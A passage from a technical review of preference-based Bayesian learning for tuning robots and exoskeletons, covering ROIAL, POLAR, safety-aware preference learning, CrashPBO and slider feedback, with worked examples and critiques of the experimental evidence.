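where μ and *s* are its posterior mean and standard deviation, and the designer chooses λ. Since the approximate posterior is Gaussian, this is the same as requiring that the probability of $f(x)>b_1$ be greater than Φ(−λ). With λ = 0.45, the learner may show a gait if there is at least a 33% chance that it lies outside the region of avoidance. With λ = −0.45, it needs a chance of 67%. An infinite λ lets every gait through.

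Safe exploration, a related field, deals with actions that could be catastrophic, so its methods use pessimistic bounds and try only actions that are almost certainly safe. The table applies three values of λ to some invented gaits, with $b_1=-1$. The last value, −2, represents a pessimistic rule that requires a probability of 98%.

| Gait | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability of being in the region of interest | λ = 0.45 | λ = −0.45 | λ = −2 |
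|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be good | 0.8 | 0.4 | over 99% | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Untried and unlike any other | 0 | 1 | 84% | allowed | allowed | excluded |
| Probably acceptable | −0.7 | 0.9 | 63% | allowed | excluded | excluded |
| Probably very bad | −1.2 | 0.9 | 41% | allowed | excluded | excluded |
| Almost certainly very bad | −1.2 | 0.2 | 16% | excluded | excluded | excluded |

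Under the pessimistic rule, the learner can't try anything unfamiliar. It has to start from a gait already known to be safe and work outwards in small steps. Li and colleagues consider this too conservative for their purpose, because an occasional unpleasant gait is tolerable. Their argument depends on the optimiser having already excluded gaits that would make the exoskeleton fall, since the learner doesn't exclude them itself. With λ = 0.45, it can choose a gait that, by its own estimate, is more likely than not to be very bad. It may even choose such gaits more often, because uncertain gaits tend to have a high information gain.

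The sign of λ also affects how many gaits the learner excludes after one bad grade. Suppose the wearer gives the lowest grade to a gait whose utility has prior mean 0 and variance 1. With an error of 0.5, the exact posterior has mean −1.29 and standard deviation 0.61. With λ = 0.45, the left side of the test is −1.02, so the learner only just excludes this gait and can still try very similar ones. (The Laplace approximation under the same probit likelihood gives −1.18 and 0.56, so the learner would not exclude even this gait.) With λ = −0.45, the learner excludes every gait whose utility has a prior correlation above 0.45 with that of the bad one, which covers all gaits within about 1.3 lengthscales of it.

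A negative λ therefore spares the wearer from bad gaits but can make it hard to correct a wrongly excluded area, because the learner then gets information about that area only from gaits outside it. A negative λ also works only if $b_1$ is low enough. If $b_1$ were −0.3 instead of −1, untried gaits would fail the test at λ = −0.45, and the learner would have no new gaits to try.

### Simulations

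Li and colleagues tested ROIAL on two kinds of invented utility function with three inputs. The first was Hartmann3, a standard test function that is smooth but not convex. The second was a set of 50 functions drawn from a GP prior on a 20 × 20 × 20 grid. The simulated person used five grades. To measure accuracy, the researchers had the model predict the grades of 1,000 random points and the winner of each comparison between consecutive points in the sample.

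The learner did nearly as well when it chose from a subset of five points each round as when it chose from all the points. Choosing from a subset of one would amount to querying at random, apart from the test for the region of interest. Picking the best of five therefore provides nearly all of whatever benefit active querying has here.

Visits to the region of avoidance fell as λ decreased, as the calculation above suggests. In a one-dimensional illustration with λ = 0.5, the learner sampled widely at first but had stopped sampling the bad region by the 20th question. On the 50 random functions, Li and colleagues compared λ = −0.45 with an infinite λ, which ignores the region of avoidance. Within the region of interest, the cautious learner predicted comparisons about as well and grades slightly better. It had sampled that region more, so in this test avoiding bad items did not reduce its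 accuracy there.

The predicted grade was usually correct or one grade away, and the predictions were better after 240 questions than after 80. The accuracy after 80 is more relevant because nobody can ask a person in an exoskeleton 240 questions, but even 80 is twice the number of gaits that each wearer tried in the experiment.

Learning slowed when Li and colleagues raised the noise of the grades from 0.1 to 0.3 and that of the comparisons from 0.02 to 0.06. They always made the grades much noisier than the comparisons because they expect people to compare more reliably than they grade. The random functions suit the learner because they come from the kind of prior it assumes. Hartmann3 is a fairer test in this respect, though it is a single function.

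### Three people and 1,750 gaits

The experiment varied four parameters: step length, step duration, and the maximum roll and pitch of the pelvis (how far it tilts sideways, and how far forwards or backwards). In earlier studies, wearers had often asked for changes to the first three, and the researchers wanted to know how roll and pitch were related. The parameters had 10, 7, 5 and 5 possible values respectively, which gave 1,750 possible gaits.

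Three people without disabilities took part. One had a lot of experience with the exoskeleton, another had less, and the third had never worn it. Each walked in 40 gaits, 30 for training and 10 for validation, without being told when the validation began. They graded every gait on a four-level scale:

| Grade | What the wearer was told it means |
|---|---|
| Very bad | Feels so unsafe or uncomfortable that the wearer never wants to repeat it |
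| Bad | The wearer dislikes it but does not feel unsafe or uncomfortable |
| Neutral | The wearer neither likes nor dislikes it and would try it again |
| Good | The wearer likes it and would keep walking in it for a long time |

These descriptions tie each grade to something the wearer would be willing to do, which probably helps different people use the scale the same way. Li and colleagues used only four grades because they thought more grades would tire the wearers and make the labels less reliable.

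The 30 training gaits are less than 2% of the 1,750 total. Thirty grades and 29 comparisons can supply at most 89 bits of information. If the gaits were unrelated and the four grades equally likely, specifying a grade for every gait would take 3,500 bits. The map therefore depends heavily on the kernel's assumption that similar gaits feel similar.

For the validation, the researchers picked at least two gaits with each of the predicted grades "bad", "neutral" and "good", and four more at random. They left out gaits that the model placed in the region of avoidance and those the wearer had already tried. They compare the predicted grades with the wearers' grades in a confusion matrix, and report that most predictions were within one grade of the wearer's.

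This is a weak result on a four-level scale. A model that always predicted "neutral" would be within one grade of every answer except "very bad". Random predictions from the top three grades would be within one grade two-thirds of the time if the wearers used all four grades equally often. There were also only 30 validation gaits, and the design guarantees just six for each predicted grade. The matrix is compatible with a useful map, but it's hard to say how much better the map is than a guess.

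The validation is also only a partial test of how well the model finds the region of avoidance. It could reveal gaits that the model wrongly classed as acceptable, but nobody walked in the gaits that the model placed in the region of avoidance. Sparing the wearers those gaits was reasonable, but it means that the experiment can't show whether the learner excluded good gaits for the sake of comfort.

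The experiment also doesn't show how well the region test protected the wearers. Li and colleagues conclude that ROIAL learns the landscape while avoiding gaits that feel unsafe or uncomfortable, but they don't report how many training gaits the wearers graded "very bad". They also used λ = 0.45 here, instead of the −0.45 in their main simulations, without explaining the change. This made the rule more permissive, so the simulated finding that a cautious learner loses no accuracy doesn't apply directly to the experiment.

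### What the maps looked like

All three wearers strongly disliked gaits with the lowest pelvis pitch or the lowest pelvis roll, but they disagreed about step length and step duration. Li and colleagues point out that a search for the best gait could not have shown which gaits everyone disliked, because it would have gathered little data on them.

To find out which parameters mattered most, they calculated permutation importance. This method shuffles the values of one parameter among the gaits and measures how much worse the model's predictions become.

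| Wearer | Step length | Step duration | Pelvis roll | Pelvis pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, most experienced | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 2, some experience | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 3, no experience | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Roll and duration matter most for the two experienced wearers, while pitch matters about twice as much as any other parameter for the newcomer. The researchers suggest that experience may change what people pay attention to, which is plausible because someone new to the machine might worry most about tipping forwards. But with only one newcomer, the study can't separate experience from personal taste. The highest importances for the experienced wearers are also close together. The importances describe the learned map rather than the wearer, and they depend on how wide a range the researchers allowed for each parameter.

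### Noisy grades and changing standards

Li and colleagues list the high noise in the wearers' grades as a limitation, and suspect that it depends partly on the wearers' experience and the order of the gaits. A new wearer might call the second gait "bad", then try a much worse one and wish they had called the second "neutral".

The thresholds are fixed, so if a wearer becomes stricter halfway through, all the later gaits will appear to have lower utilities. The model will attribute this drop to whatever features those gaits happen to share.

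The validation results can't separate noise in the wearers' answers from errors in the model. When the model predicts "good" and the wearer says "neutral", the model may be wrong, or the wearer might have said "good" on another day. If each person had walked in a few of the gaits twice, once early and once late, the repeated answers would have measured both the noise and the drift. The researchers plan a study to measure the noise directly.

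### What the grades added

The learner needed the grades to find where the region of avoidance begins, because it can't locate that boundary from comparisons alone. How much the grades improved the rest of the map is unknown, because neither Li and colleagues nor the longer accounts by Bıyık and Li report a run with comparisons alone. They don't report a run with grades alone either.

In the earlier example, where a grade and a comparison had the same error per item, the grade gave 0.90 bits and the comparison added only 0.13. But in the noise simulations, the grades were five times as noisy as the comparisons. If we use that ratio in the example, keeping the grade's noise at 0.5 and setting the comparison's to 0.1, each answer gives 0.90 bits on its own and the two together give 1.32. The grade then adds 0.42 bits to the comparison, an increase of nearly half. So grades should still be worth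 collecting even if Li and colleagues are right that people compare much more reliably than they grade, though real wearers may differ from either example.

### Wearers with paraplegia

Li and colleagues acknowledge that firm conclusions would require tests with people who have complete paraplegia, the intended users. Li later ran ROIAL with two such people. One, injured at the tenth thoracic vertebra, had over 300 hours of experience with Atalante. The other, injured at the fifth, had fewer than 30. Both used a different set of gaits, certified for clinical use in Europe, which varied in step length, cadence (steps per minute) and how far the wearer's centre of mass shifts forwards or backwards. They took a five-minute break every 20 minutes to prevent pressure sores.

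This time, building the map was the first of two stages. In a two-hour session, each person tried gaits for 15 rounds of ROIAL, again with four grades and "very bad" as the region of avoidance. In a second session, the optimisation algorithm LineCoSpar started from these results and searched along lines through the best gait found so far. It ran for 15 rounds with one person and 25 with the other, and the operator ended each session when the gait seemed good enough.

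The two maps looked similar after the first session, but the preferred gaits differed after the second. One person's had steps of about 11 cm at 74 steps per minute, and the other's had steps of about 13 cm at 80 steps per minute. The thesis prints these lengths as 0.11 and 0.13 cm, evidently a mistake for metres. Each person then walked once more in their preferred gait, without being aware that it was the preferred one, and both graded it "good".

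This is encouraging, but it comes from one trial per person. Neither person tried optimisation without the map first, so the experiment can't show whether the 15 rounds of mapping saved any rounds later. The two maps would show some similarity even if the people had little in common, because 15 answers leave most of a map close to the prior, which was presumably the same for both. The similarity might also mean that the two people shared broad preferences and differed only in the details, in which case one wearer's map would be a good starting point for the next.

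Li also used the two stages with one person without disabilities to adjust how the exoskeleton turns on the spot. A turn has six parameters, including the angle of rotation and the height and duration of each step. The session began with 50 rounds of ROIAL on a coarse grid, followed by 10 rounds of optimisation on the same grid and 40 on a finer one. These 100 rounds took far more answers than either person with paraplegia had given over two sessions.

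## Grades as safety labels in robot tuning

ROIAL uses grades to map how a wearer feels about a whole range of gaits. Engineers tuning a robot usually want to find just one good combination of controller parameters, without many falls or collisions. Scoring each trial with a numerical cost function may not save them much work, because, as *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) points out, they often end up tuning the cost function instead of the controller. The GP model can learn from a person's judgements here too, with combinations of parameters, or settings, as the items.

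### Suggestions as a third kind of answer

*POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines ROIAL with two earlier optimisation algorithms, CoSpar and LineCoSpar, in an open-source toolbox. After a trial, the person can compare the setting with earlier ones, grade it or suggest a better one. Early versions of the toolbox tuned the Atalante exoskeleton, the walking robots AMBER-3M and Cassie, a powered leg prosthesis and a four-legged robot.

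If someone trying setting *x* suggests $\bar x$ instead, the model treats this as a comparison that $\bar x$ has won:

$$P(\bar x \text{ preferred to } x)=g\left(\frac{f(\bar x)-f(x)}{c_c}\right)$$

Here *g* is the link function and $c_c$ is the noise of suggestions. A suggestion adds information about a new setting without another trial, but the person may be wrong about a setting they haven't tried. A wearer might ask for a faster gait and then find it uncomfortable. Tucker and colleagues therefore recommend setting the noise higher for suggestions than for comparisons, and higher still for grades.

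The toolbox also lets researchers simulate a person's answers. Tucker and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each combination of answer types, and each added type reduced the error, both in finding the best setting and in predicting grades. The exoskeleton experiment included no such comparison. But the simulated person was unusually good at making suggestions, always proposing the best setting within a certain distance of the one just tried. Real people's suggestions could help much less.

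### How the goal changes the next setting

POLAR can pursue either of two goals. One is information gain within the region of interest, as in ROIAL. The other is regret minimisation, which tries to keep the settings it tests close to the best one in utility. For this it uses Thompson sampling:

1. Find the tried setting with the highest estimated utility.
2. Draw a random line through it in the space of parameters.
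3. Compute the posterior for the settings on this line and all those already tried.
4. Draw one utility function from that posterior, and test the setting that is best under it.

The line keeps the computation manageable when there are many parameters. Because of the random draw, the learner tests each candidate with probability equal to its posterior probability of being the best.

The table shows the effect on three invented settings with independent utilities. The person uses four grades, with thresholds at −1, 0 and 1 and noise of 0.5.

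| Setting | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of selection by Thompson sampling | Information from a grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 78% | 0.07 bits |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 16% | 0.62 bits |
| C | −0.5 | 1.0 | 6% | 0.86 bits |

For regret minimisation, the learner will probably test A again, although its estimate of A is already fairly certain. For information gain, it will test C, which is probably the worst of the three but also the most uncertain. Regret minimisation is therefore better for a robot that breaks easily, though Thompson sampling still tests C about once in 16 draws. Neither goal by itself keeps the robot away from bad settings. POLAR applies the region test only when the goal is information gain.

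### A safety filter with four parameters

Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, added this test to regret minimisation. They tuned a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that had to walk past obstacles to a goal. An ordinary controller proposed a forward speed and a turning rate, and a safety filter changed this command only as much as needed to keep the robot clear of the obstacles.

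The filter uses a control barrier function, *h*, which here is the robot's clearance from an obstacle, adjusted for its heading. The robot counts as safe while *h* is at least zero. For each command **v**, the filter requires

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h+\varphi\|L_g h\|^2+a+b\|\mathbf v\|$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which *h* would change and $L_g h$ is the sensitivity of that rate to the command. A larger α lets the robot approach obstacles faster. The parameter φ adds a margin for errors in following the command, while *a* and *b* add margins for errors in locating the obstacles.

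The robot can get stuck if the margins are large and hit something if they are small. The learner had to find a compromise the user liked among 13,310 combinations of the four parameters.

### Two grades and a cautious test

After each round, the user compared the settings for performance and labelled each one "safe" or "unsafe". The labels follow the usual threshold model, with *r* = 2, a sigmoid link and a threshold fixed at 0. Thompson sampling could then choose only settings that satisfied

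$$\hat f(x)-0.5\,s(x)>0$$

where $\hat f$ and *s* are the posterior mean and standard deviation. This is the region test with λ = −0.5, and it requires a probability of at least 69% that the setting is safe.

Cosner and colleagues call their approach more optimistic than safe exploration, because they consider an unsafe setting undesirable but not catastrophic. The test is still quite cautious, because the prior mean is also 0, so a setting unlike any tried before has a 50% chance of being safe and fails the test. After the random settings of the first round, the learner can therefore only work outwards from settings that seem safe. In the earlier example with a probit link and noise of 0.5, one answer of "above 0" gave a setting a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.70. Here that answer would be a "safe" label, and every setting within about one lengthscale would then pass the test.

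The model also uses a single utility for performance and safety, so every safe setting must rank above every unsafe one. Suppose one setting gets the robot to the goal but brushes an obstacle, and another leaves it standing still. If a user labels the first "unsafe" and the second "safe" but prefers the first for its performance, the answers fit the model only if at least one of them is noise. The model works as intended only if the user also puts safety first when comparing settings.

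### Ninety settings in simulation and thirty on the robot

Cosner and colleagues first checked the algorithm on an invented utility function, averaging the results over 50 runs. The region test reduced the number of unsafe settings tried and hardly affected how accurately the learner located the best setting.

They then tuned the robot in three stages, testing three settings per round. In simulation, they shifted the measured positions of the obstacles by 10 cm to imitate perception errors. On the real robot, cameras located the obstacles, and each stage ended when the user was satisfied.

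| Stage | Rounds | Settings tested | Preferred α | Preferred φ | Preferred *a* | Preferred *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 30 | 90 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Laboratory | 7 | 21 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Outdoors, on grass | 3 | 9 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

In simulation, the robot passed between the obstacles with the preferred setting, while a setting based on worst-case errors was safe but failed to make progress. The paper reports "only minor safety violations" during this stage. The preferred settings also got the robot between the obstacles in the laboratory and outdoors, and the researchers tried the final one on other obstacle layouts.

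This shows that the method can produce a usable controller in 120 short trials. It's unclear how much the labels helped on the robot, because there was no run without them and no comparison with an engineer tuning by hand. The final α was also the largest value allowed, so the user might have preferred a larger one.

### Learned safety and guaranteed safety

A theorem guarantees that, under the filter, *h* stays above $-\delta^2/(4\alpha\varphi)$ if it starts above that value. The theorem holds if the error in the obstacles' positions has a known limit, *a* and *b* are large enough for that limit, and the robot's motion never differs from the command by more than δ. The guarantee still allows some violation, since with δ = 1, *h* could fall to −0.14 under the setting preferred in simulation.

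The settings the learner could choose did not meet the theorem's conditions. By the paper's own estimate, *b* had to be at least 0.485 for the simulated task, but the search allowed only values from 0 to 0.05. Such settings aren't necessarily dangerous, because the theorem assumes the worst possible errors, but with them the filter's inequality no longer guarantees that the robot stays clear of the obstacles. Cosner and colleagues acknowledge that they relaxed the requirements of the provably safe controller. Tucker and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe the same experiment as preserving safety guarantees.

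The filter still changed every command according to the measured positions. The team also limited the robot's forward speed to 0.3 metres per second, which probably made collisions much more tolerable. These protections work the same way whatever the user says about a trial. The labels affect only which parameters the learner tries, and a 69% probability of safety is an estimate from a few answers and a prior. The user's preferences can also weaken the protection. Even if all the theorem's conditions held, its limit for the setting preferred outdoors would be −0.50 with δ = 1.

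### When an unsafe setting gets a "safe" label

The model assumes that users occasionally make mistakes. With noise of 0.5, a setting whose true utility is −0.5 gets the label "safe" 16% of the time. In the earlier example, one such answer is enough for the setting and its neighbours to pass the test. If the user later labels the same setting "unsafe", the two answers cancel, its mean returns to 0, and it fails the test again. So the learner can recover from a random mistake, but only after another trial of an unsafe setting.

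A mistaken "unsafe" label carries the risk already seen with a negative λ in ROIAL, that the learner wrongly excludes a good area.

Repeated mistakes are worse because the model assumes that errors are independent. A user standing at a bad angle might miss the same near-collision every time, and each further "safe" label would make the model more confident. Cosner and colleagues didn't test the effect of wrong labels on the robot. They recorded the lowest value of *h* in each trial, and in the laboratory a motion-capture system measured the true positions, so they could have checked the labels against the actual clearances, but they don't report doing so.

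Algorithms for safe exploration offer safety guarantees, but these also depend on assumptions. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) tested one such algorithm, SafeOpt, on simulated tasks in which about half of all settings crashed. When SafeOpt had the correct GP parameters, it crashed rarely but explored so little that it did no better than random search. On standard test functions, where the researchers had to guess these parameters, it crashed slightly more often than their own method, which has no safety guarantee.

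### Crash reports without a threshold

Menn and colleagues' method, CrashPBO, also has two grades, since the user can report any trial as a crash, even if nothing broke but the user strongly disliked the result. CrashPBO adds artificial comparisons in which every successful setting is preferred to every crashed one, rather than using a threshold likelihood.

This avoids choosing a threshold or a noise level for the grades, but the utilities have no fixed zero point, so the learner can't calculate the probability that an untried setting will crash. The method also counts each report many times. With 12 successful trials and 3 crashes, 15 reports become 36 comparisons, which the model treats as independent. One mistaken crash report would add 12 wrong comparisons. The users in these experiments were consistent, and Menn and colleagues leave the effect of unreliable feedback to future work.

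In simulations where the learner compared each new setting with the best so far, crash reports reduced the share of crashed trials from 30% to 11% and slightly improved final performance. The researchers then tried the method on three robots. One, a pendulum that a motor had to swing upright, failed in 4 of 20 trials with crash reports, 8 with comparisons alone and 9 with random settings. After they added a small weight, the failures were 6, 8 and 12. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences could partly be luck.

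Three people also used CrashPBO to tune a quadcopter's backflip, with 15 trials each. Each had two or three crashes, and they ended up with different flips, one small, one round and one fast. A crashed trial took a median of 75 seconds, compared with 25 for a successful one, so avoiding crashes also saves time. The third robot, a self-balancing unicycle, had four crash reports in 20 trials on a figure-eight course and three in 20 on a ramp.

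### Grades across walking speeds and loads

Research on wearable robots has also returned to using grades. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, asked nine healthy adults to grade the assistance from an ankle or elbow exoskeleton as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable, and to compare each setting with the one before. The model turns these grades into comparisons too, but to limit double counting, it gives all the comparisons derived from one grade together half the weight of a direct answer.

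The aim was to reuse answers from one walking speed or load at another. The kernel multiplies the similarity of two settings by the similarity of the conditions in which the person tried them. With five trials per condition, sharing answers raised the correlation with a reference map from 0.644 to 0.720 for the ankle and from 0.476 to 0.526 for the elbow. Separate models for each condition would have needed about eight trials per condition for the ankle and six for the elbow to do as well. The reference maps were themselves GP estimates, fitted separately to all of a person's answers in each condition, so a closer match doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate estimate of what the person wants. With 20 trials per condition, the separate models matched the elbow maps slightly better, but sharing predicted held-out comparisons better at every number of trials tested.

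If a participant preferred the setting with the lower grade, they had to repeat both answers until the conflict disappeared. The data are therefore cleaner than a robot would get in everyday use, and they don't show how often grades and comparisons disagree. The order of the settings didn't depend on the answers, so participants could still be given a setting similar to one they had graded "unacceptable". In simulations, the model chose the settings. Sharing answers between conditions led to better final settings than using separate models when preferences changed smoothly between conditions, and to slightly worse ones when the conditions were unrelated. Baek and colleagues have not yet tested this with people.

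## Saying how much better: graded comparisons with a slider

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) used a slider instead of the two buttons of a binary choice to collect graded comparisons of robot movements. The middle of the slider, 0, means no preference. One end, 1, means a strong preference for movement A, and the other, −1, means a strong preference for movement B.

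This system learns a linear reward, with one weight per feature, instead of using a GP, so it has the same limits as the linear model in the mini-golf study. Bıyık suggests a GP version but doesn't test it. That version assumes that the person's values stay the same and come from a single reward function.

### From a reward gap to a slider position

The model starts with a person who makes no errors. Let δ be the largest reward gap between any two trajectories, and let α, between 0 and 1, be the person's saturation parameter. The person's slider position is

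$$\psi = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(A)-r(B)\ge\alpha\delta\\ -1 & \text{if } r(B)-r(A)\ge\alpha\delta\\ \dfrac{r(A)-r(B)}{\alpha\delta} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For example, suppose the best and worst trajectories differ by δ = 10 and α is 0.5. A gap of 2 then puts the slider at 0.4, and any gap of 5 or more puts it at the end. The robot knows neither α nor δ, but only their product, β = αδ, matters, so it has one extra number to learn. β is the smallest gap that the person reports as a full preference.

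A real person places the slider less exactly, so the model adds a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ to ψ. It then rounds the result to the nearest position the slider allows. With a step of 1, the only positions are −1, 0 and 1, which mean "prefer B", "about equal" and "prefer A". With a step of 0.1 there are 21 positions, and as the step shrinks towards zero the answer becomes continuous.

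If the person makes no errors, a binary answer divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one part. If the saturation point is also known, a slider answer between the ends leaves only the weights that give exactly the reported gap. An answer at an end leaves a wider region, but still a smaller one than a binary answer leaves. Wilde and colleagues use this to prove that, for the same questions and without noise, the worst possible error after slider answers is never larger than after binary ones. This is unsurprising, because a slider position also shows which movement the person prefers.

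### Choosing pairs by information or by regret

The system can choose its pairs by information gain, with the entropy taken over all slider positions. It estimates the gain by sampling, as ROIAL does, but each sample contains both a set of weights and a saturation parameter, α. The gain therefore includes information about α as well as the weights, so the system may choose a pair partly to learn how the person uses the slider.

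The alternative is to look for the pair with the greatest regret. For two sets of weights *w* and *w′*, regret is the reward lost by following *w* when *w′* is correct:

$$R(w,w') = r_{w'}(\text{best trajectory for } w') - r_{w'}(\text{best trajectory for } w)$$

The system looks for two sets of weights that are both plausible and would each be a costly mistake if the other were correct. It maximises

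$$p(w)\,p(w')\,\big[R(w,w')+R(w',w)\big]$$

where *p* is the posterior (which also covers the saturation parameter), and shows the person the best trajectory for each set. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether a customer wants milk or juice, and bringing the wrong drink would cost 8 units of reward. It also doesn't know whether the customer prefers a fast or a slow arm, and the wrong speed would cost 1 unit. If all these possibilities are equally plausible, the sum of the two regrets is 16 for the drinks and 2 for the speeds, so the robot asks about the drinks.

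The regret score doesn't involve the possible answers, so it is quicker to compute, and for the same posterior the learner picks the same pair for a slider as for a three-way choice. With information gain, the learner can pick different pairs, as it did for grades with more levels.

### Simulated drivers

Wilde and colleagues tested the slider on a harder version of the *Driver* simulation, with 10 features instead of 4. They created 71 sets of weights and paired each with four saturation parameters, making 284 simulated people. The slider noise was 0.1. They compared the slider with three-way choices, which they simulated by setting the step to 1.

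Alignment measures how closely the learned weights point in the same direction as the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match. Relative reward is the true reward of the trajectory with the highest learned reward, divided by the highest possible true reward.

| Choice of questions | Answer | Alignment after 10 questions | Alignment after 20 | Relative reward after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Three-way | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
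| Information gain | Slider | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Regret | Three-way | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Regret | Slider | 0.71 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Random | Three-way | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Random | Slider | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different ones, such as 0.77 and 0.86 for the final alignment with information gain, but the slider performs clearly better in both.

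Under each rule, 10 slider answers produced alignment at least as good as 20 three-way answers, so the slider roughly halved the number of questions needed. Random questions with a slider did nearly as well on alignment as carefully chosen three-way questions. With the regret rule, the learned weights were less accurate than with information gain, but a good trajectory was found sooner. After five slider answers, the regret rule reached a relative reward of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for information gain. The mini-golf work showed the same difference between learning the whole reward and finding the best item.

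The paper reports that strict binary choices did slightly worse than three-way ones, but gives no figures. The simulated people also followed the slider model exactly and were quite precise. When the researchers raised the noise to 0.3, the slider kept its lead in alignment and relative reward, but its advantage in predicting new answers almost disappeared. With the original four features, the slider's lead in alignment and relative reward was smaller.

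### Serving a drink

In two user studies, people taught a Fetch robot how to bring a drink to a customer. They could have preferences about which of three drinks it chose, the direction of a pan handle, whether the arm went over or behind the pan, how high it rose and how fast it moved. The system had 120 trajectories to choose from. Participants worked online and watched pairs of videos. Before starting, they wrote down their preferences on all five points, which was meant to keep their answers consistent.

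The first study had 18 participants and the second had 14. Each person answered 10 questions for every method in their study, plus 10 random slider questions for testing. They also watched the trajectory that was best under each method's learned reward and rated from 1 to 5 how well it fitted their preferences. The prediction score is the log-likelihood of the test answers, so a higher (less negative) number is better. The table gives means and standard errors.

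| Study | Answer | Choice of questions | Prediction score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slider | Information gain | −29.7 ± 1.2 | 4.2 ± 0.2 |
| 1 | Slider | Random | −36.2 ± 2.2 | 3.6 ± 0.3 |
| 1 | Three-way | Random | −51.2 ± 3.5 | 3.9 ± 0.2 |
| 2 | Slider | Information gain | −28.8 ± 1.3 | 4.5 ± 0.2 |
| 2 | Three-way | Information gain | −46.0 ± 3.1 | 4.2 ± 0.3 |

The slider gave much better prediction scores in both studies (p < 0.001), but people didn't clearly prefer the resulting trajectories. The three-way method got the higher average rating with random questions, and the slider did with questions chosen by information gain, but neither difference was significant. Wilde and colleagues suggest that ten questions of either kind were enough to find a good trajectory in this task. Neither study included strict binary choices.

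A learner that gave each of the 21 slider positions the same probability would get a prediction score of 10 × ln(1/21) = −30.4 on ten answers, or −43.9 with base-2 logarithms. The learners trained on three-way answers did worse than this uninformed guess on either base. Their predictions must have been confident and wrong, so they may have misinterpreted the answers rather than merely lacked information.

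One possible reason is that people may use "about equal" more narrowly than the model assumes. With a step of 1, the model predicts this answer whenever the noisy slider position is within 0.5 of the middle, which is halfway to a full preference. Someone who chooses "about equal" only when they can't see a difference would often answer "prefer A" instead, and the model would then overestimate the gap. The simulated people followed the model's rule, so this problem can't have affected the simulations.

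The researchers checked whether the slider did better only because the test questions also used sliders. They trained the learners from the first study on seven answers each, then tested them on three slider answers and three three-way answers. The slider still did significantly better, though six answers per person is a small test.

Participants in the two studies rated three-way choices 4.5 and 4.6 out of 5 for ease, and the slider 3.8 and 3.6. They didn't find the slider significantly more expressive. The paper doesn't report how long people took to answer, so we can't tell from it which format yields more information per minute.

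### The same answers in a Gaussian process

A GP version needs only a likelihood for the answers. Let *d* = *f*(A) − *f*(B), and number the grades from 1 ("B is much better") to *r* ("A is much better"). The threshold likelihood for single items then carries over with *d* in place of the utility:

$$P(y=j\mid f)=\Phi\left(\frac{b_j-d}{c_p}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{b_{j-1}-d}{c_p}\right),\qquad b_{r-j}=-b_j$$

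The condition on the right makes the thresholds symmetric about zero. Swapping the two items changes *d* to −*d* and should change "A is better" to "B is better" without altering its probability. Symmetric thresholds guarantee this because Φ(−*z*) = 1 − Φ(*z*). They also halve the number of thresholds to learn. A five-grade scale has thresholds at −*b*, −*a*, *a* and *b*, so only *a* and *b* are unknown.

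With an odd number of grades, the middle interval runs from −*a* to *a* and is the "same" category:

$$P(\text{same}\mid f)=\Phi\left(\frac{a-d}{c_p}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{-a-d}{c_p}\right)$$

As *a* shrinks to zero, the "same" category disappears, leaving two grades with a single threshold at zero, and the formula becomes the ordinary probit likelihood for a comparison. The "same" category also allows for a common pattern in which a person may be unable to tell A from B or B from C, yet clearly prefer A to C, because two gaps just below *a* add up to nearly 2*a*. Benavoli and Azzimonti include such limits of discernibility in their framework for GP preference models.

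The Laplace approximation needs little new work. Let *w* be the negative second derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to *d*, which has the same formula as for a single item. One graded comparison adds this block to the matrix *W*:

$$w\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the block by (1, 1) gives zero, so the answer contains no information about a change that raises both utilities equally. Graded comparisons therefore leave the constant in *f* undetermined, just as binary ones do, even though the symmetric thresholds fix the zero point of the gap. The learner still needs the anchored kernel or a few single-item grades.

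Suppose A and B are unrelated under the prior, each with variance 1, and the person judges each with an error of 0.5. The gap has a prior variance of 2, and $c_p$ is 0.71. The table gives the exact posterior of the gap for three answer formats, with thresholds at ±0.5 for three grades and at ±0.5 and ±1.5 for five.

| Format | Answer | Probability | Mean gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
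| Binary | A is better | 50% | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Three grades | A is better | 38% | 1.28 | 0.94 |
| Three grades | Same | 25% | 0 | 0.67 |
| Five grades | A is much better | 17% | 1.88 | 0.85 |
| Five grades | A is better | 20% | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Five grades | Same | 25% | 0 | 0.67 |

Averaged over the possible answers, the variance of the gap falls from 2 to 0.98 with a binary answer, 0.77 with three grades and 0.55 with five. Measured as in the earlier example, an answer with four grades and thresholds at 0 and ±1.41 gives 0.90 bits of information, compared with 0.54 for a binary choice.

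The slider is nearly a special case of this model, with evenly spaced thresholds and noise of βσ in units of utility. A slider with β = 2 and a step of 0.5 has the same thresholds as the five-grade scale in the table. Wilde and colleagues estimated σ as 0.35 in a pilot study, which gives this slider a noise of 0.70, almost the same as in the example. With 21 positions instead of five, the average variance would fall only a little further, to about 0.47.

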